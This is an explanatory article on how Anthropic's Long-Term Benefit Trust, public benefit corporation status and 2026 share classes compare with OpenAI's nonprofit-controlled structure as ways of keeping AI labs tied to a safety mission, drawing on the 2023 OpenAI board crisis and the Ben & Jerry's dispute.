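# Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and whether corporate structure keeps AI labs on mission

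## How Anthropic designed its trust, and the first doubts, 2021 to 2024

In 2021, seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, an American company that develops the Claude family of AI models. It is a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance shareholders' returns, the interests of the people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. Since 2023 it has also had a Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust), whose trustees, up to five people with no financial stake in the company, now elect a majority of its board. Anthropic adopted both arrangements to protect its safety mission from commercial pressure. It kept both when it sold shares to the public in November 2026, although its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the sale, adds new classes of stock with their own voting rights.

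Anthropic designed the trust to deal with financial pressure. Leading AI models cost so much to build that a company must keep raising money from investors. In May 2024, Billy Perrigo reported in Time that Anthropic had raised $7 billion over the previous year, mostly from Amazon and Google. A new model also earns the most if it is released before its rivals. Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told Perrigo that releasing first is at least theoretically in tension with safety, because researchers grow more confident in a model the longer they test it before launch. If a company is to hold back a profitable model, the people in charge must be able to refuse its owners without losing their jobs.

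In an ordinary corporation, shareholders elect a board of directors, which chooses and oversees the chief executive. Shareholders can also remove directors and sue them, and companies often pay directors in stock. Anthropic argued in its September 2023 announcement of the Trust that all of these mechanisms push directors toward the shareholders' financial interests. The founders first changed the directors' legal duty, and later changed who elects them.

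### What a public benefit corporation must do

Delaware, where Anthropic and most large American companies are incorporated, created the PBC form in 2013. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, a PBC's directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of those materially affected by the company's conduct, and the specific public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation (the founding document it files with the state). Anthropic's certificate commits it to building and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, "for the long term benefit of humanity." The wording has changed once. Willison (2026), who reviewed the company's successive certificates, found that the 2021 version instead read "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity."

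This duty is hard to enforce in court. Directors owe no duty to members of the public on account of the public benefit. When directors balance interests, they satisfy their duties if they informed themselves, had no conflict of interest and chose something that a person of sound judgment could approve. Only shareholders can sue over the balance, and in a private company the plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the shares. For a company worth $40 billion, that means $800 million of stock. Once the shares trade on a national exchange, the threshold drops to 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less, so shareholders with far smaller stakes could sue.

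The same test therefore protects directors who rush a model out after a well-informed discussion as well as those who delay it for safety. Israel told Time that the form gives the board "a flexibility, not a mandate," and that he knew of no way for the public to enforce the mission. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, reports that some scholars think the form is nearly redundant because courts already defer to directors of ordinary corporations who consider other people's interests.

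Leaving the form has also become easier. Delaware originally required approval from 90% of every class of stock for a company to become a PBC, according to Wilson Sonsini Goodrich & Rosati (WSGR), a law firm where two partners later helped design the Trust. The legislature cut that to two-thirds in 2015 and to a majority of the outstanding shares in 2020. Sullivan & Cromwell (2020), another law firm, noted that a majority is also enough to turn a PBC back into a conventional corporation. A company can set a higher bar in its certificate of incorporation, according to a legal summary on JD Supra.

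### The Trust as Anthropic announced it

Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation let its directors put safety first, but shareholders still chose the directors. The founders had planned for this in the investment documents for the 2021 Series A funding round, which provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that would elect its first director in 2023. Anthropic used the two years in between to have lawyers look for weaknesses in the structure and improve it.

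The Trust's power comes from Class T stock, which Anthropic created by amending its certificate of incorporation at the close of its Series C round. Only the Trust holds this stock, which is worth almost nothing as an investment but carries the right to elect and remove certain directors. The fullest early account is *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published in October 2023 by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the outside lawyers who drafted the arrangement. The Trust would elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three. Investors with preferred stock would then elect one of the remaining two, and holders of common stock, typically founders and employees, would elect the other.

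Anthropic said it phased in the Trust's power because it wanted a chance to correct an experimental structure and suspected that a young company works best with few parties to consult. The last step would come on May 24, 2027, or eight months after the board determined that the company had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. A reader quoted this clause in a comment on the LessWrong copy of *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. Anthropic raised the money well before the 2027 date, and in May 2024 Time reported that the Trust would gain its second seat that July and its third in November.

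Legally, the Trust is a purpose trust. An ordinary trust holds property for particular beneficiaries, who can sue the trustees, while a purpose trust serves a stated aim instead. The Trust's aim is the same as Anthropic's, so the trustees' job is to ensure that the company balances profit with its mission, a less strict role than a safety inspector's.

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search:

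- Jason Matheny, chief executive of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute
- Kanika Bahl, chief executive of Evidence Action, a development nonprofit
- Neil Buddy Shah, chief executive of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, who chaired the Trust
- Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety group
- Zach Robinson, interim chief executive of Effective Ventures US, a charity in the effective altruism movement

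Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, but they must first consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive. Morley and colleagues present the short terms as a way to make trustees answer to their peers. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* points to a drawback, because research on foundation-owned companies suggests that they do well when the foundation's directors think of themselves as the owners, and a trustee with a one-year term is unlikely to. Matheny and Christiano had both left by the spring of 2024, and the Trust had not yet replaced either.

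Anthropic must also give the trustees advance notice of actions that could significantly alter the company or its business. The trustees can request whatever information and resources they reasonably need, though the company may withhold some things, such as confidential customer data. These rights do not include a veto. The board decides whether to release a model, and the trustees influence that decision through the directors they elect.

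### The case for the design

Morley and colleagues start from the founders' belief that safety and commercial success depend on each other, because a company can lead on safety only if it also leads in technology and sales. The structure therefore had to bind the company to its mission without deterring investors. Anthropic itself argued from externalities, the costs and benefits that fall on people who never agreed to a deal. The general public can't bargain with an AI company as customers and workers can, and Anthropic expected the effects of AI on the public to be unusually large. It intended the Trust for extreme cases, such as making sure that managers have reason to test a model for catastrophic risks even when they could be first to market, and did not expect it to intervene in everyday commercial decisions.

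Investors soon asked whether the trustees had too much power. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back within days. Anthropic's investors and clients spent that weekend asking Israel whether the same could happen at Anthropic. He said it could not, partly because the directors the Trust elects owe shareholders the same fiduciary duties (legal duties of care and loyalty) as other directors do. TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity (And Its Own Untraditional Board)* drew a similar contrast at the time, describing a traditional board that answers to shareholders, with a trust added to pick its members.

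Israel's answer reassured investors in November 2023, but Perrigo pointed out a drawback. If Trust-elected directors face much the same incentives as the rest of the board, the Trust's influence is limited even when it elects most of the directors. That should worry anyone counting on the Trust to stop a dangerous release.

### Can shareholders overrule the Trust?

The first detailed public criticism came in 2024 from Zach Stein-Perlman, who wrote the blog AI Lab Watch. The post, "Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless," focused on a provision that Anthropic had disclosed. Most changes to the Trust would need the trustees' agreement, but a large enough majority of shareholders could change the Trust and its powers without that agreement. Anthropic called this provision a "failsafe" in case an untried design went wrong, though "supermajority override" is a more neutral name.

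Outsiders could not tell how strong the override was, because Anthropic had published neither the required percentages nor the Trust Agreement, the contract that sets out the trustees' powers. Stein-Perlman worried that a few investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, might hold enough stock to use the override. They might never need to, since trustees who know that shareholders can remove their powers may avoid provoking them. Stein-Perlman objected to the secrecy and did not argue that the Trust should have as much power as possible. Publishing the percentages would do Anthropic little harm unless they looked bad, so Stein-Perlman took the secrecy as a bad sign.

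Soon afterward Stein-Perlman obtained the certificate of incorporation from the State of Delaware and posted the key clause in AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. The clause confirms the two figures people usually cite, 75% and later 85% of the shareholder vote. As an alternative, it allows separate approval by three groups of shareholders. The thresholds rose in November 2025, a year after the Trust was due to gain its third seat.

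| Who must approve | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Route 1:** all shareholders with general voting rights, counted together | 75% (more than 25% can block) | 85% (more than 15% can block) |
| **Route 2, all three groups:** founders' voting common stock | A majority (half can block) | 75% (more than 25% can block) |
| Series A preferred stock | A majority (half can block) | 50% (more than half can block) |
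| Other voting preferred stock | A majority (half can block) | 75% (more than 25% can block) |

The second route matters because it can succeed with far fewer votes than the first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the founders held 30% of the general vote, Series A investors 15%, other voting preferred stock 40%, and employees and others 15%. Until November 2025, the second route needed a simple majority of each of the first three groups, or a little over 42.5% of all votes. From then on it would take 60%, made up of 22.5% from the founders, 7.5% from Series A investors and 30% from other voting preferred stock. Anthropic had described "sufficiently large supermajorities," which does not fit the earlier simple-majority rule.

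So a bloc that wanted to protect the Trust had to be able to block both routes, and the founders were the obvious group to do it. From November 2025, holders of just over a quarter of the founders' stock could block the second route. If the seven founders had equal stakes, any two of them could do so. To block the first route as well, the founders and their allies needed more than 15% of the general vote, and it was not public whether they had it. Stein-Perlman tried to work out the holdings but gave up because some Series C shares carried votes and others did not. Stein-Perlman still came to think, tentatively, that the thresholds were reasonable.

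Israel told Time that Amazon and Google owned no voting shares, so neither could elect directors or count toward an override. The same was true of the Series B stock, much of which the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX had originally bought. The certificate is consistent with this account, since it excludes non-voting preferred stock from both calculations. Because these investors' shares carried no votes, the founders had a larger share of the votes than of the company's value. These proportions could change, however, and Stein-Perlman noted that Anthropic's ability to create or transfer voting stock might matter as much as the thresholds. The certificate required five days' notice to the Trust before a transfer of half or more of the voting power, but Stein-Perlman would have preferred notice at 2%.

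Anthropic's announcement did not mention a further safeguard. Changing the Class T provisions of the certificate also required approval from at least 75% of the board. On a board of five, that meant four directors, so any two could block a change. The Trust was due to have two directors from July 2024. From then on, its appointees could together block an amendment that the shareholders had approved, and the Trust could replace an appointee who wavered. On this reading, the override was much harder to use than the shareholder percentages suggest, because it bypassed the trustees but still needed the approval of at least one director they had elected.

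Morley and colleagues wrote that the certificate, the Trust Agreement and the related contracts all followed the same amendment procedures, but the Trust Agreement was unpublished, so outsiders could not check whether the board's veto applied to it too. Stein-Perlman's list of the specially protected articles includes those on the Class T stock and the amendment rules but not the one that states Anthropic's public purpose, which an ordinary vote could apparently have changed.

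### Who enforces the Trust

Stein-Perlman also pointed to a sentence in the lawyers' account saying that the company, and groups of shareholders with a large enough stake for long enough, could "enforce" the Trust. That sounded as if it might let shareholders control the trustees. Someone independent of Anthropic later told Stein-Perlman that the clause is normal in Delaware and matters only if the trustees break the Trust's rules. Stein-Perlman welcomed this explanation but had not verified it.

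The statute supports the more ordinary explanation. A purpose trust has no beneficiaries who can sue, so it needs an enforcer, someone else who can hold its trustees to its terms. In Delaware, the trust's terms can name the enforcer, and a court appoints one if they do not. This rule predates the Delaware General Assembly's *House Bill No. 103*, which in August 2025 added that an enforcer acts as a fiduciary unless the trust's terms provide otherwise. That default should make it harder for shareholders to use the role simply to protect their returns.

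Delaware law did not require Anthropic to give shareholders the role of enforcing the trust. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* calls the choice "curious" for a body that is supposed to check the profit motive. Shareholders might well sue trustees who harm the company, but they would be unlikely to sue trustees who let a profitable, unsafe strategy go ahead. The clause therefore looks nearly useless as a remedy for passive trustees, though it also looks like little threat to active ones.

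### Whether the override is a flaw

Some corporate lawyers think the override is the best part of the design. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the Harvard law professor Jesse Fried makes this case in a paper with Idan Reiter. They study mission guardians, people or bodies not chosen by investors that can override them to protect a company's purpose. Their cautionary example is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought it in 2000, it accepted independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule the parent company on the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors refused to renew the brand's Israeli license. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and several American states sold their Unilever holdings. In 2022 Unilever overrode the directors by giving the licensee permanent rights to sell in Israel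 and the territories it controls.

Fried concludes that guardians whom nobody can remove may wreck both the investment and the mission. Anthropic's "kill switch," as Fried calls it, keeps them cautious. If investors strongly object to a plan, Fried writes, "I expect the guardians will back off." Stein-Perlman, who was alarmed by the same mechanism, also expects it to work mainly as a threat, but the two disagree about whether the trustees' caution is good. Caution would be welcome if trustees were about to destroy the company over a symbolic dispute, but it would defeat the purpose of having them if they were trying to stop the release of a dangerous and very profitable model. Fried concedes that the arrangement is untested.

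Other critics thought Anthropic faced larger pressures than the argument over voting thresholds addressed. Daniel Colson, who runs the AI Policy Institute, a research group, told Time that Anthropic's overwhelming priority was to keep up with the leading developers. If the company ran out of money, its board might have to choose between collapse and a bad deal with a big technology company, no matter who had elected the directors. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* adds that Anthropic and OpenAI both designed their structures to resist shareholders, but left employees and suppliers who have large stakes in future profits free to press for profit over the mission. Those groups can overrule a board without a vote by threatening to take their labor or computing power elsewhere.

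## OpenAI's board crisis and its new structure, 2023 to 2026

In November 2023, employees and a large investor overruled OpenAI's board in just this way. On paper, that board was much stronger than Anthropic's Trust. It controlled the whole company, shareholders could not vote it out, and it apparently owed no duty to investors.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations. These were too small for its plans, so in 2019 it moved its staff and operations into a for-profit subsidiary, in which Microsoft invested $1 billion. Microsoft later committed up to $13 billion and held 49% of the subsidiary. Investors and employees could earn only a fixed multiple of what they put in, and any profit above that cap would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's directors, who chose their own successors, controlled the subsidiary and had to pursue the nonprofit's mission of building safe artificial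 general intelligence (AI that can do most work as well as people) for the benefit of humanity. Every investor received a warning to view the investment "in the spirit of a donation" (quoted in Fried and Reiter, 2026, *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*).

### Five days in November 2023

On Friday, November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board had six members. Three worked at the company: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, who chaired the board; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The outside directors were Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. At noon, Sutskever and the three outside directors told Altman on a video call that he was out as chief executive and director. The board said publicly that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft learned of the decision only minutes before the public did. Brockman resigned in protest, and Mira Murati, the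 chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

Microsoft and other investors spent the weekend pressing for Altman's return, while OpenAI's senior managers negotiated with the board. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the directors that it could not be their duty to let the company die. One of them answered that the company's destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission." That was a defensible reading of the nonprofit's legal duties. On Sunday the directors appointed a second interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, who had run the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft responded by announcing that Altman and Brockman would join it to lead a new AI research team.

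On Monday about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter saying they would leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Murati signed it, as did Sutskever, who had taken part in the dismissal and now publicly regretted it. On Wednesday, November 22, the board agreed to bring Altman back as chief executive, and every remaining director except D'Angelo agreed to step down. Microsoft also gained the right to send an observer to board meetings. Altman rejoined the board the following March.

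The directors' reasons remain in dispute. Fried and Reiter, relying on press reports, think safety was at least part of it, because some directors thought Altman was commercializing products too fast and telling them too little. The board had learned of ChatGPT's release only after it happened. But according to Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026), an independent review found that a breakdown in trust prompted the decision, not concerns about AI safety. The two accounts are partly compatible, since a board that can't rely on what its chief executive says can't oversee safety either. The directors were not trying to block a particular model, however, so the crisis is only indirect evidence of what happens when a board tries to.

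The crisis is evidence about where power lay at OpenAI. The board had the right to dismiss Altman, and his dismissal took effect at once, but the board could not keep the company running without him. Most of OpenAI's value depended on people who could resign together, and Microsoft had the money to employ them all. The employees also had a share in the profits that the board was putting at risk. Directors elected by Anthropic's Trust would face the same threat, because no voting arrangement can oblige staff to stay or investors to keep funding the company.

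### The restructuring of 2025

OpenAI then tried to end the nonprofit's control. Under a plan announced in December 2024, the subsidiary would become a public benefit corporation without a profit cap, and the nonprofit would keep a large but non-controlling stake. The Japanese investor SoftBank had made new funding conditional on removing the cap.

OpenAI could not do this alone, because the attorneys general of Delaware, where the nonprofit is incorporated, and California, where it operates, both supervise charities. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits, and *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) identifies OpenAI's as "all of humanity." After talks with both offices, OpenAI agreed in May 2025 to leave the nonprofit in control. The restructuring, completed on October 28, 2025, turned the nonprofit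 into the OpenAI Foundation and its subsidiary into OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation.

According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation received 26% of the company, a stake then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation also has a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

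The Foundation's control comes from its Class N stock, which carries the power to appoint every director, and not from its 26% stake. Anthropic's Class T stock similarly lets the Trust elect a majority of directors. The Foundation could therefore sell its entire stake and still choose the board, a point Bracy (2026) raised in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* with securities regulators in mind. The other shareholders' one counterweight is that holders of two-thirds of the shares outside the Foundation can remove up to a third of the directors in any 12 months. Fried and Reiter expect this power to matter little, since the Foundation can immediately replace those directors with people of its choosing.

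The most unusual of the attorneys general's conditions, which appears in both states' terms, requires the company's directors to consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security. Anthropic's directors have no such rule and may balance profit against safety in every decision.

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) also requires the Foundation's consent for a sale of the company or a change to its stated public benefit. The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission or the loss of its power to appoint directors. Either side can take a dispute to the San Francisco Superior Court, and neither can end the agreement alone.

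A safety and security committee of the Foundation's board can require the company to reduce a model's risks, and can halt a release even when the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Anthropic's trustees have no power this direct. But under OpenAI's internal rules, Stokel-Walker reports, a group of staff first assesses a model's risks, and then the chief executive or a delegate decides whether it is safe enough to release. The committee would therefore have to overrule Altman to stop a launch he had approved.

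The agreement's protections could be weakened. The Foundation keeps control only as long as it holds the Class N stock, which its board may decide to give up. The agreement also requires only advance notice of changes to the safety committee's authority, although California could argue in court that the committee must keep its power to halt releases. Fried told Gioino that if investors balk at the structure when OpenAI goes public, the company may ask the attorneys general to loosen the terms. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) reported that OpenAI was considering an IPO in 2027.

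### The same people on two boards

When the restructuring closed, seven of the Foundation's eight directors also sat on the company's board. OpenAI said this would avoid "fragmented governance." It also meant that most of the people responsible for restraining the company were also running it. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement protects the mission better than earlier proposals did. But she said that for directors who serve on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

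The Foundation has its own financial reason to want OpenAI to grow, since its grants depend on the value of its OpenAI shares. Anthropic's Trust, by contrast, owns nothing that rises with Anthropic's value. By December 2026 the Foundation was the largest charity in the United States, with $167 billion, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

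The attorneys general had asked for some separation between the two boards. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the OpenAI Foundation's board and attends the company's board meetings without a vote. A second director had to be in the same position within a year. In July 2026 the Foundation instead increased the overlap by appointing two finance executives, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, to both boards. On September 9 it appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and former trustee of Anthropic's Trust, to its own board and the safety committee. He also observes the company's board without a vote.

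That left nine of the Foundation's 11 directors on both boards. *OpenAI Report Card*, an assessment that critics of the restructuring published in October 2026, says OpenAI met the minimum requirement for nonprofit control "but not the intent," and notes that Christiano arrived about six weeks before the deadline. California may have asked for more than his appointment. Its wording calls for "at least one current NFP director" besides Kolter to serve only on the nonprofit's board, which could mean that someone already on both boards had to leave the company's. Delaware asked only for two directors outside the company's board, and even the critics accept that the appointment complied. Christiano's place on the safety committee probably matters more than the number of nonprofit-only directors, because the committee can halt a release.

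### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, filed a suit in 2024 accusing OpenAI leaders Altman and Brockman of breaking a founding agreement. He dropped it that June and filed a similar one in August. Gioino reports that a federal jury ruled against him on May 18, 2026. The verdict left the 2025 structure in place, with the two attorneys general as its outside enforcers.

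The case did reveal new information about conflicts of interest. *OpenAI Report Card* uses trial documents and related reporting to show that Altman held stakes worth more than $2 billion in about nine companies that did business with OpenAI. One deal, signed about two months after OpenAI's agreement with California, was a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo all owned shares. Separating the two boards would not remove this kind of conflict, since someone who sat only on the Foundation's board could still own shares in a supplier. A House committee has opened an investigation, and ten state attorneys general have asked the federal securities regulator to examine Altman's dealings before any share sale.

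### The argument that guardians can do too much

Most critics of OpenAI and Anthropic fear that their mission guardians will give way to investors. Fried and Reiter agree that this may happen, but they also warn that guardians may take drastic steps that hurt investors and set back the mission, a combination they call "double trouble." A loss to investors alone would not show that the structure had failed, since guardians are meant to sacrifice profit when the mission requires it. The danger arises because guardians choose their own successors, so investors can't discipline them, and because nobody can measure "benefit to humanity" well enough to base a bonus on it.

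After Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it controlled the ice cream maker's finances and operations and appointed its chief executive. Independent directors filled nine of the 11 board seats and had authority over the brand's integrity and social mission. The arrangement held for two decades, and the two sides kept their disputes private. The board says it persuaded Unilever in 2008 not to close a factory in Vermont.

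The break came on July 19, 2021, with the announcement that the Israeli license would lapse at the end of 2022. The independent directors objected to sales in the territories Israel controls beyond its 1967 borders. Israeli law forbids sellers to refuse customers because of where they live, so leaving those territories in practice meant leaving Israel. State pension funds sold their Unilever holdings in response, including New York's, which had $111 million of stock.

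Fried and Reiter say Unilever's market value fell by almost $10 billion within a very short period, while Gioino says it fell by $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months. Neither figure isolates the effect of the dispute, because Unilever published disappointing results at about the same time. Unilever overrode the directors in June 2022. They sued and later settled, then sued again in 2024. Unilever spun off its ice cream brands in 2025.

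Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI. The directors nearly wiped out the investors, yet Altman stayed, most of the directors left, and Sutskever and Murati eventually started competing companies. OpenAI may have become less safe as a result.

Fried and Reiter think Anthropic is less likely to suffer such a collapse, for several reasons. The Trust's purpose includes shareholders' interests, so its trustees never have to ignore them. The Trust also elects only four of seven directors, or 57%. Some decisions listed in an unpublished agreement with investors may need 61% of the board, or the consent of the director elected by preferred shareholders, so the Trust-elected directors may need another vote even when they all agree. Above all, Fried and Reiter count on the supermajority override to keep the trustees cautious.

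### How far the three cases go

Fried and Reiter acknowledge that the evidence is thin. They know of only three companies where guardians have a mission sharply at odds with investors' interests. They exclude Hershey and the drugmaker Novo Nordisk, whose controlling bodies rely on company profits to fund their good works, and Patagonia, which has no outside investors. Those exclusions are reasonable, but they leave two failures and one company that has yet to face a crisis. One of the failures came after 20 workable years, over a political issue that Fried and Reiter think fell outside the brand's mission. Fried has also served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes.

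A larger problem with the inference is that in both failures the mission suffered after the guardians lost. Sales in Israel continued because Unilever found a way around the directors, and Altman returned because OpenAI's staff and investors defeated the board. Even the formal protection at Ben & Jerry's could be broken. Its new parent company imposed a term limit in late 2025 that removed the chair and two other independent directors, and the rest resigned rather than sign its code of conduct. The former directors are contesting this in court. A shareholder vote to dismiss the guardians would have given investors a faster and cheaper way to win, but it is hard to see how it would have helped the mission, except by discouraging the guardians from starting a fight they were going to lose.

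Fried and Reiter concede much of this. They say the override makes Anthropic's guardians more likely to do too little, and that they don't know whether society is better off with guardians at OpenAI whom investors can't remove. They prefer Anthropic's design mainly because they think it poses less risk to investors.

They argue that a supermajority of shareholders would be unlikely to override the guardians when humanity was actually at risk, and might fear public criticism or government intervention if it did. This assumes that shareholders would recognize the danger. Before a release, the evidence about a model will often be ambiguous, and the trustees may see a serious risk where investors see the loss of a quarter's sales. The threat of dismissal would put the most pressure on guardians in these disputes, when they most need to hold out.

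Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, compares OpenAI and Anthropic with Google, an ordinary for-profit corporation, and concludes that all three resolve tensions between mission and money in favor of money, because AI costs so much to develop. On that view, overactive guardians are a minor worry compared with this more familiar danger. Fried and Reiter take a similar view of the short run. They doubt that OpenAI's current directors will repeat 2023 and think those directors may well be tempted to put profit or growth first. They warn instead about future directors, whom nobody can foresee, just as nobody at Unilever in 2000 foresaw the fight of 2021.

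They also doubt that guardians at one or two companies can do much for the public, since rivals without guardians will take whatever profitable work those companies refuse. Few founders seem eager to copy the model. Gioino notes that neither Sutskever nor Murati put guardians in charge of the companies they started after leaving OpenAI.

### OpenAI and Anthropic compared

The table sets OpenAI's structure since October 2025 beside Anthropic's as it stood before the share sale of November 2026.

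| | OpenAI | Anthropic before its share sale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who picks the directors | The OpenAI Foundation | The Trust and the shareholders |
| How many the guardians pick | All | Four of seven |
| Who can remove the guardians | The Foundation's own directors; investors cannot | A large enough supermajority of shareholders, by changing or ending the Trust |
| Which public authority can enforce the mission | The attorneys general of California and Delaware | None with a comparable role; shareholders can sue |
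| Who can stop a release | The chief executive, or the Foundation's safety committee over his objection | The board; the trustees have no veto and act through the directors they elect |

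## The Trust in practice and the 2026 share sale

The Trust's right to elect most of Anthropic's board matters only if the trustees use it, and they were slow to do so. According to Time, they could have filled three of the five seats from November 2024. They had elected one director by then, and apparently did not elect a third until February 2026. That month, a new charter gave the Trust four of the seven board seats.

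| Date | Directors elected by the Trust | Trustees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spring 2024 | None yet | Matheny and Christiano have left; Shah, Bahl and Robinson remain |
| May 2024 | Jay Kreps joins | |
| May 2025 | Reed Hastings joins | |
| June 2025 | | Richard Fontaine joins |
| January 2026 | | Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joins |
| February 2026 | Chris Liddell joins | |
| April 2026 | Vas Narasimhan joins | |
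| May 2026 | Kreps leaves | |
| July 2026 | | Ben Bernanke joins; Bahl and Robinson have left |
| October 2026 | | Christopher Stubbs joins; Cuéllar has left |

All four directors came from business. Kreps co-founded the software company Confluent, Hastings co-founded Netflix, and Narasimhan runs the drugmaker Novartis. Liddell was chief financial officer of Microsoft and General Motors and served in the first Trump administration, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Names Former Microsoft, GM Executive Liddell to Board* (2026).

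When Narasimhan joined the board on April 14, 2026, Anthropic announced that directors chosen by the Trust now formed a majority. Outsiders could not tell which four it meant, because the announcement of Liddell's appointment had not mentioned the Trust. Some readers thought Anthropic was counting Daniela Amodei, its president and co-founder, which would have made the majority much less independent. The pseudonymous LessWrong writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, worked out by elimination that the fourth was Liddell, since common shareholders had elected Daniela Amodei and her brother Dario, the chief executive, and investors with preferred stock had elected Yasmin Razavi.

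On that count the majority lasted less than six weeks. Kreps resigned on May 22, presumably over a conflict of interest, and his seat was still empty in early October. That left the board with three directors elected by the Trust and three elected by shareholders. Under the charter in force at the time, the chief executive could break a tie if he was a director and had no conflict of interest. So if the Trust's three directors had voted to delay a model and the other three to release it, Dario Amodei could have broken the tie.

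The trustees could have prevented this by electing a fourth director. They do not appear to have done so before the November listing, though the only evidence is that nobody reported an appointment. The episode showed that the Trust can lose its majority through a single resignation and its own delay, a weakness overlooked in the debate over shareholder overrides.

### Who the trustees are now

By October 2026 only Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, remained of the original five trustees. Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a national security think tank. Bernanke chaired the Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis. Stubbs is a Harvard physicist who belongs to JASON, a group of scientists that advises the government on national security. He had advised a Harvard faculty on generative AI and helped it get access to models including Claude, according to The Harvard Crimson's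 *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026). The fifth seat was vacant and remained so when Anthropic filed its final prospectus.

Anthropic's prospectus lists AI safety first among the kinds of expertise the Trust is meant to have, but none of these four has made a career of it. Paul Christiano was the technical safety researcher among the first trustees, but he now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) says the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body." In *Anthropic adds ex-Fed chair Bernanke to its AI trust*, Stan (2026) calls Bernanke a heavyweight addition to a structure that critics still question.

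There is a reasonable case for such trustees. Their main power is to choose directors, which requires judgment about people and institutions more than the ability to test models. Anthropic (2026) presented Bernanke as someone who had studied economic upheavals and managed one, and Daniela Amodei said his judgment would help the company anticipate how AI affects workers and economies. Someone with an established reputation outside the industry also has little to lose by annoying an AI company, while a career safety researcher may have friendships, grants or job prospects that depend on one.

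That case is weaker when the question is whether a particular model is dangerous. The trustees reportedly receive Anthropic's reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards before its release. Without a specialist among them, they must rely on the company's staff to interpret those reports, or bring in outside experts. Appointing a safety researcher to the vacant seat would partly fix this.

In *Anthropic After the IPO*, Zinner (2026) found from the final prospectus that the trustees still choose their own successors and can renew their terms without limit. They now choose successors by majority vote, after giving advance notice to the board's nominating and governance committee.

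### Five classes of stock

Anthropic filed its prospectus on October 26, 2026, and its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19. It sold about $81 billion of stock to the public at $83 a share and another $26 billion privately to seven technology companies. With the extra shares the underwriting banks had an option to buy, the total came to nearly $120 billion.

The public could buy only one of five classes of stock.

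| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share in profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public, the founders and other shareholders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
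| T | The Trust (one share) | Elects and removes four of seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

The general vote covers most matters shareholders decide, including the election of the three directors the Trust does not choose. Since Class F carries more than half of the votes, the founders can win any of these votes even if every other shareholder opposes them. The prospectus warns buyers of Class A stock that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote.

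The founders' votes far exceed their financial stake. Each owned about 240 million Class A shares before the sale, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. That is roughly a tenth of the company for all seven combined. Each has pledged to give away 80% of that stock. Because Class F is a separate share, the founders keep their 50.1% even if they give that stock away, and however much new stock Anthropic issues. Dario Amodei also votes the shares of two charities, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*.

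Founder control is common among technology companies. Lichtenberg cites figures showing that 15 of the 31 that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Anthropic is unusual in combining founder control with a trust that elects most of the board.

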